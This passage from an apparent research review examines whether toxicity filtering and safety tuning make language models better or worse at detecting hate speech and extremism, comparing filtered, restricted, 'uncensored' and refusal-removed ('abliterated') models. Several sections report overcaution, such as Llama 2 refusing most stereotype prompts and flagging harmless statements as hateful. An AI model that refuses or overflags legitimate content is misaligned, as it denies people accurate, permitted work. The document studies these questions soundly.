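| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 0.901 | 0.857 | 50% |
| None | 100% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 42% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 0.881 | 0.839 | 40% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 0.875 | 0.828 | 35% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 0.873 | 0.819 | 30% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 0.843 | 0.756 | 20% |

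Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text and worse at identifying it. Identification was measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a classification threshold, so a shifted threshold can't explain the decline. On the hardest test set, made up of posts designed to fool hate-speech classifiers, the strictest filter raised the chance of ranking a hateful post below a harmless one from about 16% to 24%. Further training on labelled posts did not eliminate the difference.

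But the losses were uneven. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the AUC fell only from 0.911 to 0.902 under the strictest filter. ToxiGen focuses on subtle and implicit hostility, so it is probably the closest of the datasets used to the moderator's polite post about expulsion. Filtering might therefore harm detection of polite extremism less than the averages suggest. Alternatively, training on labelled ToxiGen examples may have hidden a larger gap, which would still affect a moderator who prompts a model without that training.

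The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, and training on less data might make a model worse at any task. Several of Longpre and colleagues' other results suggest that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Toxicity identification improved both when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and when a quality filter removed more than half of C4. In the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, removing the code and mathematics (19% of the data) made almost no difference, while removing the books (7%) lowered the identification score by 1.3%. The books contained more toxic text than the other sources.

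A cleaner control would remove the same amount of non-toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such an experiment on small models. Removing all the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the training data, slightly lowered general performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance just as much but did not reduce the models' bias as much. The small loss of performance therefore came from having less text, and the drop in bias from losing toxic text in particular. The experiment did not measure detection, so it can't show whether detection would change in the same way as general performance or bias.

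Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on most versions of the data, so some differences could also be due to chance. They report results for unfiltered C4 twice, and the two AUCs on one test set are 0.912 and 0.931, so differences of a point or two on a single test set mean little. The averages over all four sets are much closer, at 0.889 and 0.888, which makes the drop to 0.843 after filtering hard to dismiss as noise. On the Pile, the same filter lowered the average from 0.886 to 0.862.

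### Adding toxic text on purpose

If removing toxic text makes identification worse, adding some should improve it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added posts from the forum 4chan to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture. The posts came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, so they probably contained far-right ideology as well as abuse.

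Their explanation starts from how a model represents concepts. Researchers often picture each concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal states. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. An entanglement of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another concept's, so changing one necessarily changes the other.

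In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, the features that appeared rarely in training had the highest entanglement. As Li and colleagues added more examples of these features, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text might represent toxicity along a direction shared with an unrelated concept.

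The larger models behaved roughly as this account predicts. Li and colleagues gave them four worked examples and asked whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. The models answered consistently better as the share of 4chan posts in their pretraining data rose. This improvement could partly reflect a better-placed threshold for calling a statement toxic, so Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the model with none. This small gain suggests that the model's internal states separated toxic from non-toxic text more clearly.

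Adding posts also lengthened training from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens and found little difference on a general-knowledge test, but they did not report this comparison for detection. Some of the gain in detection could therefore come from training on more text of any kind.

The added posts made the models more toxic at first but easier to detoxify. Before further training, the model with 10% 4chan posts scored 49.5 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the model trained on clean text scored 41.4. After preference optimisation, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. Li and colleagues did not measure how well the detoxified models recognised toxic text.

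All of these models are tiny by current standards, and no later study seems to have repeated the identification tests at a much larger scale, but research on other kinds of filtering gives some indication of what to expect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered models learned medicine as if they had about 7,000 times less computing power. If toxic text behaves like medical text, filtering it could damage identification more in large models than in Longpre and colleagues' small ones. The damage may be less than this comparison suggests, though, because Rathi and Radford set out to remove a whole subject, while a toxicity filter leaves plenty of calm writing about racism and extremism.

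*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that, with enough computing power, a model performs best when trained on unfiltered web text, which gives developers a different reason to filter less. That finding concerns low-quality text and general performance, so it doesn't show how toxic text affects detection.

### How much extremist text remains

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one in 2,000 documents in Dolma contains an extremist narrative or hate speech, despite the dataset's toxicity classifier. A first model flagged documents in their sample of 200,000, and GPT-4o mini accepted roughly 200 of them. A close reading of 30 suggested that about half of the 200 were extremist or hateful, which makes about 100 documents in 200,000, or 500,000 per billion.

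Extremist narratives alone are rarer, appearing in ten of the 30 documents, which would give about one document in 3,000, or 330,000 per billion. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, excluding code, so the combined rate for extremist or hateful documents implies about 2.5 million of them. Nikolaev and Mattheis give only hundreds of thousands, to allow for tenfold overcounting.

They call this a lower bound because they could not recheck the nearly 200,000 rejected documents, and a small random sample of those would have contained too few extremist ones to be useful. But the true number could still be lower, because the estimate also depends on the 30 documents. With so few, the true share of extremist or hateful texts among the flagged documents could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would mean about 70 documents instead of 100.

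The extremist material may also underrepresent jihadist propaganda. None of the 30 documents contained any, although one was a news story about jihadist terrorists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove jihadist material more strictly because official lists of terrorist organisations focus on jihadist groups. Thirty documents are too few to establish this imbalance, but a model trained on such data could easily learn far-right language better than jihadist language.

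Half a million documents per billion is a poor guide to what a model learns. A single paragraph counts as much as a four-page tract. The documents cover many groups and topics, and perhaps only a handful contain KLASP. The count also leaves out the histories, news reports and encyclopaedia pages that explain extremist language, and a model may learn more about a code from one of those than from a hundred posts that use it.

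### What filtering implies about safety tuning

The evidence only partly supports the claim that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes models worse at detecting extremism. Models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were worse at identifying toxic text when they were trained on less of it. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether the same holds for extremist ideology. Toxicity filters tend to keep polite extremist writing, so they could harm detection of it less than detection of cruder posts.

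Even if filtering makes models worse at detecting extremism, safety tuning may not. Longpre and colleagues compared models that were pretrained on different texts and had no safety tuning. Suppose two developers start from the same base model, pretrained on thousands of Stormfront posts, and only one adds safety tuning. Filtering can't explain any difference in how well their models detect extremism, because both have the same pretraining. When only a finished chat model is available to test, filtering remains a possible explanation for any post it misses.

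### One model to write and another to monitor

A developer who wants a chatbot that rarely writes abuse and a moderation tool that recognises it could train a separate model for each. Longpre and colleagues come close to proposing this when they advise developers to choose a filter to suit the model's purpose, and to use an inverse filter for models meant to identify toxic text. The chatbot would then learn from text heavily filtered for toxicity, and the moderation tool from text with the least toxic pages removed.

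The gain may not justify a second round of pretraining. The inverse filter raised the average AUC to 0.901, from 0.889 with no filter. One of Li and colleagues' small models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 graphics processors, but pretraining a second large model would be far more expensive. The company would also have to run the monitor on every post and keep it away from the public, since it would write abuse more readily than the chatbot. Continuing to train an existing model on forum posts is cheaper, and it helped XLM-T grade radical content.

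Companies already use separate monitors called guardrails to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Developers usually adapt them from general-purpose models, so they don't show what unfiltered pretraining would add. Separate monitors also make errors of their own. Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails of similar size and found that MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60), but Meta's Llama Guard agreed less with both MD-Judge (0.34) and Qwen3Guard (0.30). Whether a sentence is flagged can therefore depend on which guardrail a company chooses. All three also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. In the sample of 500 sentences, the students would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

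A single model might be enough if developers kept the toxic text and labelled it. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist text or keep it with suitable context. Prabhumoye and colleagues' method adds context by putting a short statement before each pretraining text to indicate whether it is toxic. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered toxicity on ToxiGen prompts from 41 to 19. They did not test its effect on detection, but a model trained on correctly labelled abusive posts might well recognise such posts better than a model trained without them.

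## Restricted and unrestricted models compared on hate speech

A moderator worried that safety tuning makes a model miss extremist posts can download one with fewer restrictions, usually labelled "uncensored". Some people expect such models to judge hateful text more objectively because they carry less of a developer's moral training. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) tested this idea by comparing models with strong safety restrictions and models with few on explicit and implicit hate speech. Implicit hate speech conveys hostility without stating it. They also had the models answer as people with particular political views.

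The restricted models had a "strict accuracy" of 69.0%, compared with 64.1% for the unrestricted models. If safety tuning damages detection, the restricted models should have done worse.

### A smaller gap than in the preprint

The restricted models' lead was three times as large when Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) first released the study as a preprint.

| | Preprint, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
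|---|---|---|
| Restricted models | 78.7% | 69.0% |
| Unrestricted models | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Gap | 14.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Unrestricted models' errors per 100 restricted-model errors | 169 | 116 |

Selvaganapathy and Nasim do not explain the change in either abstract. The unrestricted figure stayed exactly the same, so whatever they revised probably affected only the restricted models or their answers. They may have changed which models counted as restricted, or how they scored refusals. If they left refusals out of the preprint's scores and counted them as errors in the published version, the restricted models' score would fall and the unrestricted models' score would hardly move, because unrestricted models seldom refuse. Refusing about one post in eight would lower the restricted models' score from 78.7% to 69.0%.

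If refusals caused the drop, the restricted models judged posts as well as the preprint suggested when they did answer. If a different choice of models caused it, the size of the gap depends heavily on which models a researcher picks.

The wording changed along with the number. In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim described safety alignment (their term for this kind of training) as an "ideological anchor" that made models resist political personas. In the published abstract, they write only that higher performance goes together with greater resistance. A comparison between different models can't establish the causal claim they made in the preprint.

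### Explicit hate, implicit hate and irony

Both figures combine explicit and implicit hate speech, but the moderator's polite post about expulsion is much more like the implicit kind.

A pooled score can almost completely hide a model's failure on implicit hate. *ParsHate* (2026), a benchmark of Persian texts, reports results for versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 fine-tuned on labelled examples. Both reached an average F1 of 84 on explicit hate, but on implicit hate Llama scored 3 and Gemma 6. Only 7% of the hateful texts were implicit, so these low scores barely affected the overall result, yet implicit texts made up about 31% of the hateful texts that Llama missed. For GPT-5 the share was 22%, but it also flagged neutral metaphors as hateful.

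Restricted models could therefore score higher overall and still do worse on the posts that most resemble polite extremism. Suppose a test has equal numbers of explicit and implicit posts. If restricted models got 88% of the explicit posts and 50% of the implicit ones right, they would average 69.0%. If unrestricted models got 74.2% of the explicit posts and 54% of the implicit ones right, they would average 64.1%. These scores are invented, but they reproduce the published gap exactly, even though the unrestricted models do better on implicit hate.

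One study gives some reason to expect uneven scores of this kind. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested models on texts in which hatefulness and profanity varied separately. The models did worse on subtle hate without profanity and on harmless text with it, apparently because they relied too much on swearing as a sign of hate. A model that does this will do well on crude abuse and badly on the moderator's post.

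Selvaganapathy and Nasim found serious failures on irony in all their models. An ironic post might thank a minority for "enriching" a town by burgling every house in it, and a model has to recognize that the thanks are insincere and the accusation is hateful. Models with few restrictions failed too, so restrictions can't be the only reason. They might still make the problem worse, but testing that would require separate irony scores for the more and less restricted models.

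Performance also varied widely with the group a post targeted. An average across groups depends on how many posts the test contains about each one, so a 4.9-point lead may not hold for a moderator who works mainly on anti-Muslim propaganda, for example.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found the models systematically overconfident, so a platform couldn't use the models' confidence to find their mistakes. A platform might send posts to human reviewers when the model reports less than 80% certainty. If the model reports 95% for nearly everything, including its errors, reviewers will see few of the posts it misclassified. An overconfident model can still distinguish hateful posts from others, because its figures can all be too high and still be highest for the most hateful posts.

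### Political personas

Instructions to adopt a political persona, such as a committed conservative or socialist, changed the judgements of the unrestricted models more than those of the restricted models.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. They then had the models judge whether content was harmful while playing the most extreme personas, of which there were 400 according to the University of Queensland (2026). Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful, which altered precision and recall. On a task about political targets, they also tended to defend their own side.

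This pattern looks more like a shift in the threshold for labelling text as hateful than a change in the ability to recognise hate, with extra correct detections and extra false alarms roughly cancelling out in the accuracy figure. Civelli and colleagues compared architectures, model sizes and types of input, so their results don't show whether safety tuning weakens the effect. They found that larger models agreed more closely with personas of the same ideology. If the restricted and unrestricted models in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's study differed in size, that could explain some of the difference in how they responded to personas.

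Personas also complicate the main result. In the published abstract, Selvaganapathy and Nasim describe their comparison as one of models deployed with political personas. If the two accuracy figures include answers given in character, an unrestricted model could score lower because it followed its persona closely. Told to answer as someone who sees nothing wrong with a slur, it might obey that bad instruction and label a post harmless that it would have flagged without the persona. A moderator who never uses personas wouldn't encounter this problem and would need to know the models' accuracy without them.

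Resistance to the prompt's influence is usually useful in moderation, because two employees who word their prompts differently should get the same answer about the same post. It is less useful when the model's ordinary judgement is wrong, because describing a different point of view may not easily correct a restricted model that treats political hostility as mere disagreement, as GPT-4 tended to do with extremist tweets.

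### Differences other than safety tuning

In the published version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim conclude that "censorship-as-deployed" describes the difference between their restricted and unrestricted models better than safety alignment alone. Each restricted model is deployed as a complete product, with its own pretraining data, size, later training and skill at following instructions, any of which can affect how well it labels hate speech.

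Differences between the base models alone could produce this result. For example, safety tuning might have lowered the restricted models' score from 75% to 69.0%, while the unrestricted models came from weaker base models that never scored above 64.1%. The restricted models would still score higher, even though safety tuning had made them worse. It is equally possible that safety tuning raised the restricted models' score from 60% to 69.0%, in which case the comparison would understate its benefit.

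Skill at following instructions could matter just as much, depending on what "strict accuracy" means, which Selvaganapathy and Nasim do not define in their abstract. A strict rule might count a reply as wrong unless it contains exactly one of the permitted labels, so a model that writes a thoughtful paragraph about a post but omits the label would get no credit. If unrestricted models judged posts just as well as restricted ones but 7% of their replies were unusable, their score would drop from 69.0% to about 64.1%, and formatting would explain the whole gap. "Strict" might also mean that the model had to name the exact type of hate speech, which would penalise a model for calling an implicit post explicit.

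The gap in accuracy could also come from the threshold for flagging posts alone. The unrestricted models may have separated hateful from harmless posts as well as the restricted models did, but flagged too few or too many.

Still, a comparison of models as deployed is useful to a moderator choosing between a restricted and an unrestricted model, who doesn't need to know which stage of training made the difference. The published result gives that moderator no reason to prefer unrestricted models for hate speech in general. It is much weaker evidence about safety tuning. It makes a large loss of detection somewhat less likely, because other advantages of the restricted models would have had to offset that loss, but they could easily have offset a loss of a few points.

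### Seven systems on the same sentences

Models can differ far more than these two groups did, even when all their developers restrict harmful output. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on the same 1.3 million sentences. Four were general chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and one was Perspective API.

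Fasching and Lelkes generated the sentences from templates. A hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call for exclusion or harm. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful combinations, so a difference between two groups couldn't come from harsher wording about one of them. The researchers gave the chat models no definition of hate speech, to see what each model would classify as hateful.

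Every system returned a score between 0 and 1. Average scores across all the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The chat models Mistral Large and GPT-4o averaged 0.797 and 0.569. The table shows average scores from six of the systems for hostile sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
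| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Of the seven systems, OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest scores to sentences about "woke people" and the second-highest to the same sentences about Christians. How lenient it is compared with the others depends on the group, so no single adjustment to its scores would bring them into line with the rest. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2.

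The systems also differed in the score at which they flagged a sentence as hateful. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the answers that Mistral's moderation service had a fixed cut-off of about 0.63 and OpenAI's had one of about 0.40. Mistral's service still flags readily because its scores are so high. The chat models had no fixed cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hateful, whatever score it gave, but the threshold was higher for other groups. A researcher who sets one threshold for all groups, or compares two systems' scores directly, would misread the results.

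Fasching and Lelkes also wrote friendly sentences about each group to measure false alarms, and some of these concern extremism. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about white nationalists scores above 0.99, whereas OpenAI's gave 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false alarms because praising a group isn't attacking it. They suggest that Mistral's service reacts to the group's name and OpenAI's to the sentence's tone.

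A moderator looking for extremist ideology could reasonably flag "All white nationalists are great people", because it endorses a movement that wants to exclude people by ancestry, even though it attacks nobody. Mistral's service would flag that sentence, and it might well flag a historian's neutral sentence about white nationalists for the same reason. OpenAI's would flag neither. Neither behaviour shows an understanding of the ideology, and a hate-speech score would count OpenAI's as correct. How well a model detects hate speech is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it detects extremism, even without considering safety tuning.

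If finished systems respond this differently to identical text, the average accuracy of a small group of models will depend a good deal on which models are in it. A different selection of restricted and unrestricted models might shrink, widen or reverse the 4.9-point gap. The disagreement between systems can't be compared directly with that gap, because one is measured in scores and the other in accuracy.

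The study's templates contain no coded language, in-jokes or surrounding conversation, so a system that handles "All [group] are" sentences well may still fail on a real forum thread. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences that contained pejorative terms, so its averages cover only the sentences it scored.

### The same model with refusals removed

Researchers could avoid most of the differences between models that complicate Selvaganapathy and Nasim's comparison by testing a restricted model against a version of the same model with its refusals removed. Volunteers publish many such versions. The two would have the same size, pretraining data and original developer.

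The comparison isolates the effect of refusals only if removing them changes nothing else. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. ("Abliteration" is the usual name for one method of removing refusals.) The models received briefings on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the coming weeks. Two original models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, made 10,800 predictions without refusing any. Their altered versions made another 10,800 from identical briefings.

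| Change after removing refusals | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both altered versions predicted rises more often, whether the market rose or fell that week. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

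None of the four versions had any real skill at predicting which shares would win or lose. The alteration didn't change that, and only made the models more inclined to give one of the two answers. On a hate-speech test, such an inclination would look like a change in the threshold for flagging posts. If an altered model's detection rate for hateful posts were 7 points lower than the original's, a researcher might credit safety tuning with better detection, when the alteration had only made the model read posts more charitably. Fafuła raises the possibility that the optimism reflects a more general positivity. Gemma and Qwen also changed differently in confidence, so a researcher couldn't measure the side effect in one model and subtract it from another's results.

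Predicting shares in Polish is a very different task from labelling hateful posts, and the study is a draft by one independent researcher who took both altered models from a single publisher. The finding shows that nobody can assume removing refusals leaves the rest of a model unchanged, but it doesn't show that doing so would change hate-speech labels by a similar amount, or at all.

Fafuła also found errors unrelated to the removal of refusals. The altered Gemma came with an outdated file for assembling prompts, which garbled the model's instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the correct file. An earlier pilot, which compared an original and an altered model compressed with different tools, suggested that removing refusals made a model less doubtful. With uncompressed models, however, Gemma's confidence figures showed more doubt after the removal. Similar errors could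 lower an unrestricted model's score on hate speech, so researchers need to check the exact text that each version receives.

Removing a model's refusals, even perfectly, would test only how refusals affect detection, not how safety tuning as a whole does. The model would keep whatever else it learned about hateful text during safety tuning. If the versions with and without refusals label posts equally well, refusals do little harm to detection, but the rest of safety tuning could still have improved or damaged detection in both.

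## Cautious models that flag too little and too much

A safety-tuned model that doesn't refuse to label a post may still label it cautiously, and that caution could lead it to flag too little or too much. Two studies found opposite errors in Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023 and that refuses unusually often. It labeled pro-Russian posts as neutral in one study and harmless statements as hateful in the other.

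### Pro-Russian posts labelled neutral

In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) had four models label posts about the Russia-Ukraine war as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. The posts came from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and the models were Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon, all from 2023 or early 2024. Specialists had judged most of the posts pro-Russian, but all four models called most of them neutral. Rogers and Zhang had first noticed this bias towards neutrality in GPT-3.5, which they used to sort Weibo posts for *The Russia–Ukraine War in Chinese Social Media* (2024).

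To see whether safety tuning was responsible, the researchers compared the labels with each model's tendency to refuse. Leidinger and Rogers (2024) had measured this tendency in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* by giving the models openings that invite a stereotype, such as "Why are Asian parents". When refusals were identified by set phrases such as "I'm sorry", Llama 2 refused 72% of the openings, Mistral 62%, Qwen 40% and Falcon none. A classifier that recognised other wordings found refusals in 29% of Falcon's replies but ranked the four models in the same order.

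The models fell into that order again on Weibo, with Llama 2 the most inclined to answer "neutral" and Falcon the least. If refusals and neutral labels were unrelated, the orders would still match by chance one time in 24, so the match is only weak evidence of a link. A bigger problem for the idea is that Rogers and Zhang describe the differences in neutral labeling as small, although the refusal rates ran from 0% to 72%. Falcon often completed the stereotypes with offensive remarks, yet it still called most of the Weibo posts neutral. Whatever produced most of the neutral labels probably affected all four models about equally.

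### Other reasons for a neutral label

Rogers and Zhang print the models' labels for five posts that the specialists considered pro-Russian and GPT-3.5 considered neutral.

| Content of the post | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian forces capture a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | Neutral | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Ukrainian |
| A British man leaves his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Pro-Ukrainian | Neutral | Pro-Ukrainian |
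| Sanctions don't work and they harm civilians | Pro-Russian | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Most Russians trust Putin | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian |
| Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy | Neutral | Pro-Russian | Neutral | Neutral |

Some of these errors seem to come from weak Chinese. In Llama 2's summary of the first post, Russian forces capture the *mother* of the dead soldier. This omits the insult, which was the reason to read the post as pro-Russian. But weak Chinese doesn't explain the models' overall ranking by neutral labels. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and should have interpreted the posts best, yet Falcon gave fewer neutral labels. A model with weak Chinese may guess, which would spread its answers over all three labels. Falcon's two pro-Ukrainian labels look more like guesses than caution.

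The prompt also favoured neutral answers. It described neutral posts as ones that provide "factual updates" and report battlefield developments without assigning blame. Its examples of pro-Russian language were two insulting nicknames for Ukrainian soldiers. The post about Hungary reports a fact, blames nobody and contains neither nickname. "Neutral" is a defensible answer under those instructions, and a model with no safety tuning might well give it.

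The specialists corrected GPT-3.5's labels using diagrams that grouped the posts by narrative, which gave them more context than a single post. They would have seen the Hungarian story among other attacks on Western sanctions, and the story of the British man among others that discredit refugees. Other research supports their view of Weibo as a whole. *Across the Firewall* compares Weibo narratives with 8.26 million news articles and finds more matching articles on Russian sites than on Chinese, Ukrainian or American ones. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Chinese opinion leaders who portray Ukraine's armed forces as Nazis and justify Russian war crimes. But neither finding shows that a particular post, read alone, is pro-Russian.

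A channel can promote an extremist ideology without stating it in any one post, for example by reposting true stories about crimes by immigrants and nothing else. A model that judges one story at a time can't detect this selection, however it was trained.

Rogers and Zhang report the overall mix of labels, but not how often the models wrongly took a side on posts that the specialists considered neutral. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or distinguish a model that avoided taking sides from one that couldn't tell the sides apart. The four models were also finished products, and the study included no untuned versions for comparison.

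### Harmless statements labelled hateful

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and a smaller version of Llama 2 on implicit hate speech. They took 1,200 statements each from the datasets Latent Hatred and SBIC, and 260 from ToxiGen. Half of each set was hateful, and they excluded statements that contained profanity.

They asked the question in five ways, each time with six worked examples. The table shows two of them. In the first, the model answered yes or no and then explained its answer. In the second, it completed the phrase "It is a … statement" with "hateful" or "neutral". Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall, and because the classes were equal in size, the false-alarm rate follows from these:

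false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Each cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

| Model and prompt | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, explanation | 61% / 33% | 79% / 26% | 88% / 6% |
| Llama 2, fill-in | 93% / 63% | 93% / 41% | 96% / 18% |
| Mixtral, explanation | 81% / 51% | 86% / 23% | 93% / 8% |
| Mixtral, fill-in | 100% / 99% | 98% / 76% | 96% / 22% |
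| GPT-3.5, explanation | 72% / 26% | 79% / 10% | 95% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5, fill-in | 69% / 25% | 80% / 8% | 92% / 0% |

With the fill-in prompt, Llama 2 flagged 63% of the harmless statements in Latent Hatred, even though "neutral" was one of its two permitted answers. So a general preference for the word "neutral" doesn't explain its labels on Weibo.

Zhang and colleagues trace the false alarms to harmless statements that mention sensitive groups or topics, such as a news item about vandals who targeted the home of black women. ToxiGen's harmless statements, such as one about Muslim migration in the 19th century, were less charged, and the models rarely flagged them. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They found that putting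 topic cues in front of harmless comments changed how often models flagged the comments.

Another of the five prompts asked Mixtral to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No". With this prompt, Mixtral flagged every statement in SBIC, hateful or harmless, but only 16% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and none of the harmless ones. This difference is hard to explain by high or low sensitivity to hate speech. Mixtral may have been responding more to the lettered options or the worked examples than to the statements themselves.

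Llama 2 separated the classes poorly on Latent Hatred, with a d′ of about 0.7 with the explanation prompt and 1.1 with the fill-in prompt. With the explanation prompt, Mixtral reached 0.9 and GPT-3.5 reached 1.2. Llama 2's weak result may have nothing to do with safety tuning, since it was a small model working on difficult statements. Zhang and colleagues didn't test its base version, so the effect of tuning can't be isolated.

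### Confidence that doesn't reveal the errors

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They measured confidence in three ways: the percentage the model stated, the agreement between its answers to varied prompts, and the probability it assigned to the answer it gave.

On Latent Hatred, Llama 2 gave most of its answers a probability above 90%, but only about 64% of its answers were right. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.15. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the error was only 0.08, because the percentages clustered between 70% and 80%. This clustering may come more from imitating the six worked examples, whose percentages averaged 73%, than from an ability to estimate its own accuracy.

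The confidence scores were also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On Latent Hatred, Llama 2's correct answers had a higher probability than its wrong ones in 64% of comparisons. For Mixtral's stated percentages, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues call this figure an AUC, but it compares right answers with wrong ones rather than hateful statements with harmless ones. They recorded the probabilities of both possible answers, so they had much of what they needed to calculate an AUC for discriminability.

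### How caution could produce both errors

Caution means avoiding the worse mistake, and which mistake is worse depends on the task. Suppose a model puts the probability that a label applies at p. A decision-maker who wants to keep the expected cost of errors low should apply the label when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 75% if wrongly accusing someone of spreading propaganda is three times as bad as missing a case, and 25% if missing hate speech is three times as bad as a false alarm. A model that puts p at 50% in both tasks will then call the Weibo post neutral and the harmless statement hateful. Language models don't work through this formula, but training that penalises one mistake more than the other could have the same effect. Such training needn't change how the model ranks the posts, so this kind of caution could cause both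 errors without reducing discriminability.

Comparing Llama 2 across two studies is a poor test of this idea, because they used different model sizes, languages and prompts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found that the same models made both errors. He had three small models from 2023 and 2024 label tweets for hate speech, offensive language and the author's stance on abortion, among other tasks. The first two columns of figures give recall, then the false-alarm rate.

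| Model | Hate speech | Offensive language | Tweets labelled as opposing abortion (correct share: 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68.4% / 23.9% | 27.1% / 3.1% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 94.9% / 60.4% | 68.8% / 16.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% / 53.3% | 73.7% / 18.1% | 43.9% |

Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the non-hateful tweets as hateful, but they also labeled many anti-abortion tweets as neutral. Zephyr tended to avoid strong labels in both cases, particularly "offensive". It missed almost a third of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged about as many others, so its estimate of the share of hateful tweets matched the correct 43%.

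The models differ much more in how readily they flag text than in how well they distinguish text that should be flagged from text that shouldn't. On hate speech, d′, which measures this ability to distinguish, is about 1.2 for Zephyr and 1.4 for the other two models. On offensive language, it is about 1.3 for Zephyr and 1.5 for the others. Zephyr's low recall on offensive language therefore comes mostly from a high threshold for flagging.

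Zephyr also weakens the case for a link between refusals and neutral labels. Leidinger and Rogers found that it refused only 18% of the openings that invited stereotypes, compared with 62% for a slightly earlier version of Mistral. If a tendency to refuse made models choose neutral labels, Zephyr should have chosen them less often than Mistral on abortion, but it chose them more often. Abortion is one topic, however, and Kotte had only 280 tweets about it.

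Kotte also tried to make the models more cautious by telling them that they were committed to safety and to avoiding harm. All three then flagged slightly fewer tweets, with Mistral's share falling from 75.2% to 70.0%. More caution about missing hate speech should have raised the share, so the drop could reflect caution about making accusations. However, a different prompt, which described the model as a text-classification function and never mentioned safety, lowered the share further in all three, so the wording about safety may have had no particular effect. Safety tuning could also act quite differently from a sentence in a prompt.

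### Newer models

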